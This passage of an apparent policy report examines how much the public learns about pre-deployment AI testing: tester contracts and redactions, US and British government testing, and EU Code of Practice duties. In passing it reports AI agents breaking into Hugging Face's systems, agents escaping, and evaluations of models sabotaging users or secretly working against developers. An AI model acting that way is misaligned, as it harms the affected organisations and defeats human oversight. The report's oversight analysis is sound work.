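Cards also go out of date because developers keep changing models after launch. On one of OpenAI's tests on violent crime, where higher scores are better, GPT-5.5 Instant originally scored 0.913, then 0.959 after an update in May 2026 and 0.967 after another in June. OpenAI published these figures together in August and warned readers not to compare them directly with scores in older system cards, because its test questions and grading methods also change. Scores in cards from different years may therefore differ even if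 safety has not changed.

### What contracts let testers publish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside testers usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Readers can rarely tell from public information alone whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

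Outside testers usually start by signing a confidentiality agreement. Reuters saw one contract that bars a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but with AI the confidential details may be the ones readers need to judge a risk.

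A developer's right to review an outside tester's report before publication can amount to a veto. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers this and advised them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

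Developers can also influence a report by commenting on it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions had been affected by worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

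Redactions, or passages removed for confidentiality, range from minor to drastic. Those in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed them publicly and wrote that they didn't affect the conclusions. The redactions in METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic were much more serious. They removed analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also limited how METR could explain its detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

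Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The concern about speeding up other developers deserves some weight, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks that METR was studying. But commercial sensitivity gives Anthropic a financial motive to redact, and readers can't tell which reason applies to a given passage.

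One remedy is to let a trusted outsider read the full text and judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR received the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. The public still can't see the redacted passages, but it doesn't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

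A developer can also ask for a report to be delayed. Even a short delay matters when developers replace models quickly. For example, a report on Mythos 5.1 published ten weeks late would describe a model that already had a successor.

The developer decides what goes into its own system card, whatever the contract allows the tester to publish elsewhere. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so testers may have findings that the card leaves out.

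### A pilot that companies could leave silently

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies provided their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed which confidential details it could disclose, and then published a report about all four.

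The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a good deal of control. Any company could have left the pilot without the public finding out, up until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR flagged this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

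METR was unusually open about these compromises, and nothing it has disclosed suggests that it changed a conclusion to please anyone. But it published less than it could have, partly because it needs good relations with the companies to keep its access.

Readers can sometimes see how an outside review changed. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating research. The update allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. Each version has an appendix on the differences between them.

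### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

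Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

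Anthropic's other evaluators get less. It has planned three tiers:

- Tier 1 evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Tier 2 evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Tier 3, which METR has, combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those in tier 2.

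An announcement that an organisation is "an independent evaluator" at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether the organisation can publish freely. According to Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, Reuters first reported that SecureBio was in tier 1, then removed the statement after Anthropic deleted it from its post.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements differ a lot in subject and in how much the public is likely to learn:

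| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one very large training run | Its assessment, within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
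| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo disclosed the most detailed terms. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

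Critics complained mostly about access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and decide much of what they investigate.

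On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI, mainly because METR can see more. Their publication rights differ less, since Apollo and METR both have to accept redactions and both can tell readers about them. But limits on access and conversations can keep a problem out of a report as effectively as a redaction, because an assessor can publish only what it finds.

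Both programmes focus on what happens inside the companies, and neither includes a promise to report on each new model, so they could produce excellent reports without making any pre-deployment evaluation more open. The heavily redacted November report on Anthropic is weak evidence about how the October terms will work, because McCandlish described that report as separate from the embedded programme.

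### Scoring the reports

The contracts and announcements are promises. To measure practice, someone has to check what the published reports contain.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues did this on a large scale with a tool called Evaluation Cards, which gathers published benchmark results and flags what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, based its list of desirable information on 52 papers about evaluation. They then applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

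- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Such details include the prompt template and the settings that control how randomly a model answers.
- The typical (median) benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the tool looks for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
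- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Where developers and outsiders reported the same results, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test and developers filled in none. That fits the earlier finding that outsiders describe tests of social harms in more detail. But 16.6% is still very low, so an outsider's report can easily be a 4 on the openness scale without coming close to a 5.

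These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to catastrophic risks, and they don't separate tests done before release from later ones. Some of the missing details may also exist in documents that the underlying databases didn't capture. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence of how hard published tests in general are to repeat than of how open pre-deployment evaluations are.

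STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists what a developer's report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how the developer ran the tests and how the results affected its decisions. An outsider could grade a published system card against the standard to measure what the developer actually disclosed, rather than what it pledged to disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The questions changed between the two editions, so the fall is hard to interpret. The index also covers much more than testing, including training data and how people use the models, so a company could describe its safety tests well and still get a poor score.

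Brundage and colleagues want outside reviews to follow a standard format that covers the scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, as well as how much confidence the review can support, on a scale of four assurance levels. They put the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain influence if such reviews became normal.

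Under the proposal, company boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public could get a summary or redacted version. Each report would state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a developer updates a model every month, a finding could lapse within weeks.

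## What can the public learn about government testing in the United States and Britain?

The US government has named five developers that agreed to let it test their models, but it has published no report on an American model since 2024. The British government has published more, usually in aggregate or after the models came out. In both countries, much of what the public knows about particular tests comes from developers, journalists and letters to legislators.

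### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May 2026, the American institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

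The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* says that Reuters tried the link on 11 May and got an error page. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed, but for a time the public had to rely on news reports for three of the five names.

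President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things:

- Develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.
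- Design a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The order says it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and doesn't require them to tell the public anything.

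The term "covered frontier model" is narrower than "frontier model" because the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The government may still test such a model, since NIST lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the institute's subjects and gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could also decline to take part, that officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or that reviews could be too short to find the risks.

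The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, who themselves get it before the public does. News reports often describe the framework as giving the government 30 days before the model's release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks, the government would have the model 44 days before the public launch. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, slightly more than the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would also comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

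Developers also had reason to wonder how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. These dates come from *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's text. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

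### What the American institute has published since June

On 9 June, the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd cited two CAISI reports on Chinese models from DeepSeek as examples of its useful public work.

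Accounts differ on when publication stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports had suddenly ceased (the story is also available in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Yet CAISI issued its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the June instruction. No later report on a particular model is known. In late November, the news section of the institute's page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

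Both July reports concerned Chinese models that were already available. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the June instruction, or relaxed it for a few weeks. Either would reconcile the Journal's account with the AP's, but nobody in government has explained the sequence of events.

The instruction removed less information about pre-deployment testing than the headlines implied, because very little was public. NIST's list of the institute's publications included only two pre-deployment evaluations, both from 2024, so CAISI had published none for well over a year before the instruction.

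The institute's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the AP that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring it more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered, because there are no new reports to compare with other testers' results.

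### A framework for participants' eyes only

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials wouldn't say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. One White House official conceded that the material was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

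Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said the White House had no plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process. Staff briefed the industry on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then. Companies that weren't invited would have to decide whether to take part without being able to read the framework.

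The framework appears to cover a small set of models. Politico reported that it would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *View*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. If these accounts are right, the framework excludes the Chinese open-weight models on which CAISI has published reports and covers American models on which CAISI publishes nothing.

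CBS News reported that, as of 10 September, the framework was still secret and nobody was required to release results or say who took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

### The lawsuit and the blank pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government documents. It sued the agencies on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text and legal basis, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the rules for granting access. It expressly did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. Even if the lawsuit fully succeeds, the public would therefore learn how the process works and who takes part, but not how any model performed.

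One of the four, the White House science office, quickly produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) showed on 15 September, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The readable text revealed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from Cairncross's office, written for all four agencies. It withheld 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on a small news site, summarises the index that came with the letter:

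| Records | Pages | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 24 May | Draft executive order on AI security |
| 1 | 7 | 31 July | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model |

The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified, but the official said in August that the material was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. The letter also says that the agencies can't separate out any part of the seven pages for release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

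The index is more informative than the 132 pages. It shows that officials were treating at least one model as "covered" by 25 June, the date of the first message and five weeks before they finished the framework. That model could plausibly be GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to a small group of trusted partners the next day. It could also be Mythos 5, because the government at first restored access only for trusted partners after the June suspension. All 28 messages could concern a single model, so their number doesn't help much in counting models.

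### The security reason and the replies to it

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It withheld the names of trusted partners partly because they came from the developers' confidential customer lists. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy more broadly, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also doubted there was much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

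Critics mostly accept that some details should be secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for narrow restrictions on information that could help an attacker, and for publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. Otherwise people may suspect that political connections determined whether a company passed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other developers and testers began working on ways to prevent a repeat, but Protect Democracy complains that they can't find out whether the government tests for that kind of failure.

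The critics have the stronger argument for publishing names, dates and procedures. A list of tested models would not help anyone break into a hospital's computers. There is more reason to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and make its scores meaningless.

The threshold falls somewhere in between. Hiding the exact threshold from the public does little to stop a developer from tuning a model to score just below it, because the order already lets officials share their assessments with developers.

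### What outsiders can still measure in the United States

The public can answer some questions about the American system, though often only because a company or journalist has supplied the information:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which developers have agreements with the institute? | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
| Which developers use the new framework? | No official list; OpenAI says it submitted a model |
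| Which models has the government received? | No official list; Altman named Astra |
| What makes a model "covered"? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| What are the tests? | A classified hacking benchmark and other, unspecified work |
| How long do they last? | A maximum of 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What did they find? | Nothing published on American models since 2024 |

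Developers' system cards fill some of the gaps, such as how long the American institute had access to certain Claude models. Developers are therefore the main public source on how the government tests their products.

Nobody outside government can calculate what share of the models covered by the order have been tested. The official total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many covered models were tested, and a secret threshold determines how many models are covered.

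Voluntary submission could also inflate reported coverage. If the NSA designates only submitted models, officials could report 100% coverage no matter how many strong models they never received. They may avoid this error by running the benchmark on other developers' models after release, but no public source confirms that they do.

### What Britain publishes

British testing depends on developers' consent too. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the British institute's testing was still voluntary, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promoting a "single set of global principles and standards", which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme", according to Business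 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The institute's best-known publication, the Trends Report of December 2025, pools results from more than 30 models. A reader can learn how quickly AI is improving at biology or hacking, but usually not how a named model performed or whether the institute tested it before release. Pooling the results protects developers from unflattering comparisons and probably makes them more willing to hand over models.

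The institute also reports on individual models. On 1 December 2026, for example, it published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated company network. Naming the models makes the findings much more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy one.

Both models were already on the market by then, but the tests may have come earlier. Henry de Zoete confirmed in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the letter predates the network results and doesn't show whether that test was part of the work behind them. On the openness scale used earlier, the test scores a 2 based on the letter alone, because the public knows that it happened and who did it. It scores a 4 if the December results came from the same test. The timing of the British work on GPT-6.2 Astra is unknown.

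The delay matters even if all the testing came before release. At least nine weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra's release and the December report, since news of de Zoete's letter had appeared by 25 September. OpenAI released a successor during that time.

De Zoete's letter is unusual because it also named a model that the institute did not get, Mythos 5.1. Ministers usually refuse to comment on particular models, but with this letter, anyone counting tested models can move Mythos 5.1 from "unknown" to "not tested" for the British institute. The letter answered a committee of Parliament, so legislators' questions can bring out facts that the institute doesn't routinely publish.

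The director also wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This suggests that the institute aims to test models that advance the field and may skip minor updates. It could therefore be testing a large share of the important releases even if it tests a small share of all releases, but it hasn't published a list of the releases it considers jumps.

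### Who gets to test first?

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. The US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

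This makes the request itself fairly well established, but its effects are less clear. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and Mint inferred that the company appeared to be following the request. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't say so. The US official also described the request as the policy for "every new frontier model", yet the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra in time, or perhaps officials applied the policy less strictly than the official described.

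The institute that tests second may have very little time. Suppose a developer has a model ready 35 days before launch. If both institutes start at once, each could have up to 35 days. If the American institute takes the full 30 days first, the British institute gets five, perhaps only three of them working days. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, the British institute gets none, even though nobody has refused it access. The developer could avoid this by delaying the launch, but that costs it money.

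The arrangement might have had some benefits. If a model can break into government networks, it makes sense to fix those networks before more people get access to the model. But the British institute is a close partner with its own security staff, and its testers might find a weakness the Americans missed. Testing in parallel would let the two governments compare results before release, as they did in 2024.

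The administration dropped the request 17 days after Politico's story. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

The institute's evaluation of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that month is weak evidence that the reversal changed anything, because the reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. A statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or the institute that British testers had received a later model before its release would be better evidence. The reversal only allows developers to share their models, and they can still decline.

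## How do legal duties in the EU, China and US states compare with voluntary testing?

The American and British institutes can test only the models that developers agree to share. The EU, China and several US states impose legal duties, but none requires government testing of every frontier model before release. The EU relies mostly on developers and the outside testers they choose. China checks public AI services' answers, and California requires developers to publish an account of their own assessments.

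### Where the EU's outside-tester duty comes from

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. It presumes that any model above its compute threshold is one. Developers must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later.

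Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to use outside testers comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, and Article 55 doesn't mention them. Developers may rely on a code to show that they comply with Article 55, according to the text in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

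*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out signatories' commitments on safety and security. Signatories promise to run their own tests and to have qualified, independent outsiders test the model for each systemic risk. A tester is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or operationally and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

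Some past arrangements would probably not have met that definition. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it their analyses and raw data. Google's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google also paid the testers, though payment alone probably doesn't make a tester dependent. The model came out before the duties applied, so this arrangement did not breach them.

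ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges developers to use outside experts to test very capable models. Her statement is firmer than the wording of Article 55. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they aren't.

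The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including discrimination, privacy and the environment, but they decide whether any of these is a systemic risk for their model. The Code therefore requires assessment of four of the six risks in the earlier grid and leaves bias and privacy to the developer's judgement.

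### How a developer can comply without outside testers

A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or a later one that has been through a full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

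- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible errors or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

Suppose the reference model scores 60% on hacking and 45% on biology, and its successor scores 60% and 55%. The developer could skip outside testing for hacking but would still need it for biology.

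This exception saves scarce testers from repeating their work on trivial updates. But small gains could add up, because the Code seems to let a model that used the exception serve as the next reference, as long as it completed the rest of the assessment. After ten updates that each raised the score by two points, the newest model would score 20 points above the last one tested by an outsider. If the AI Office noticed, it could object that the combined gain is material.

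The Code also excuses a developer that looked early for qualified testers and failed to appoint any. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The wording of the exception doesn't distinguish between testers who decline because they are busy and those who decline because the developer offered poor terms.

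A developer can therefore follow the Code fully and still have low coverage. For example, if it releases ten models in a year, six might be similarly safe on every risk, and it might fail to find testers for another. Outsiders would then test the other three, so coverage would be 30%.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report on each model. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and gives the results of all relevant tests, with the methods used. It also includes:

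- the access and resources that in-house and outside testers had;
- any available reports by outside testers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow;
- the reasons for choosing those testers, or for using none;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Five samples help an official understand a test, but they can't confirm its results. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, the chance that five random samples show no misbehaviour is 0.97^5, or about 86%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also provide any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

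The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, so the AI Office doesn't approve releases in advance. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials could then receive the test results three weeks after customers get the model. Under the American framework, officials can get the model itself weeks before launch, but only if the developer volunteers it.

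Developers may not redact the copy they send to the AI Office unless national security law requires them to. If the classified US benchmark showed that an American model was alarmingly good at hacking, US secrecy law might stop the developer from telling the AI Office.

The AI Office should still know more about coverage than anyone else, because developers notify it of the models the law applies to, and signatories' reports show which of those had outside testers. It could publish the share that had outside testers without naming any company.

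The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. A list would provide one of the missing numbers by settling which models belong in the total, at least for the EU.

### What the public receives

Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they needn't publish one for a similarly safe model. The summary gives the results and safeguards at a high level, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. The Code doesn't require the summary to name the outside testers or state how long they had. A system card like those American developers already issue could serve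 as the summary, so readers might not notice a change.

The Code by Samwald and colleagues gives clearer rights to people who test models after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. A developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, and promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. The Code doesn't limit publication delays for tests done before release, and existing confidentiality agreements still apply to those tests.

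### Who has signed, and what the Commission has enforced

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frontier models the Code covers.

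The Future of Life Institute assessed the flagship models of nine companies in mid-2026. Five of these companies (56%) have signed the safety chapter: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and xAI had not named any outside testers for their flagships, while Meta had named its testers but has not signed. A signature is therefore weak evidence that outsiders tested a particular model. Mistral and xAI may have used an exception, decided the rules didn't cover their models, or told only the AI Office about outside testing.

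Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The Commission said that more than 30 companies had received requests but wouldn't name them, according to Boursorama's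 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq applies that figure to a separate set of requests about copyright and training data, so the number of developers that had to answer questions about outside testing is unknown.

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. It is slightly surprising that the Commission had to ask, because signatories' Model Reports should already have contained this information. Some reports may have lacked detail, or the Commission may have wanted answers from developers that hadn't signed. Neither the reports nor the replies are public.

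Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned from the press of some incidents involving escaped AI agents, although the law requires developers to report serious incidents. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the most demanding duties also depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the signers want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

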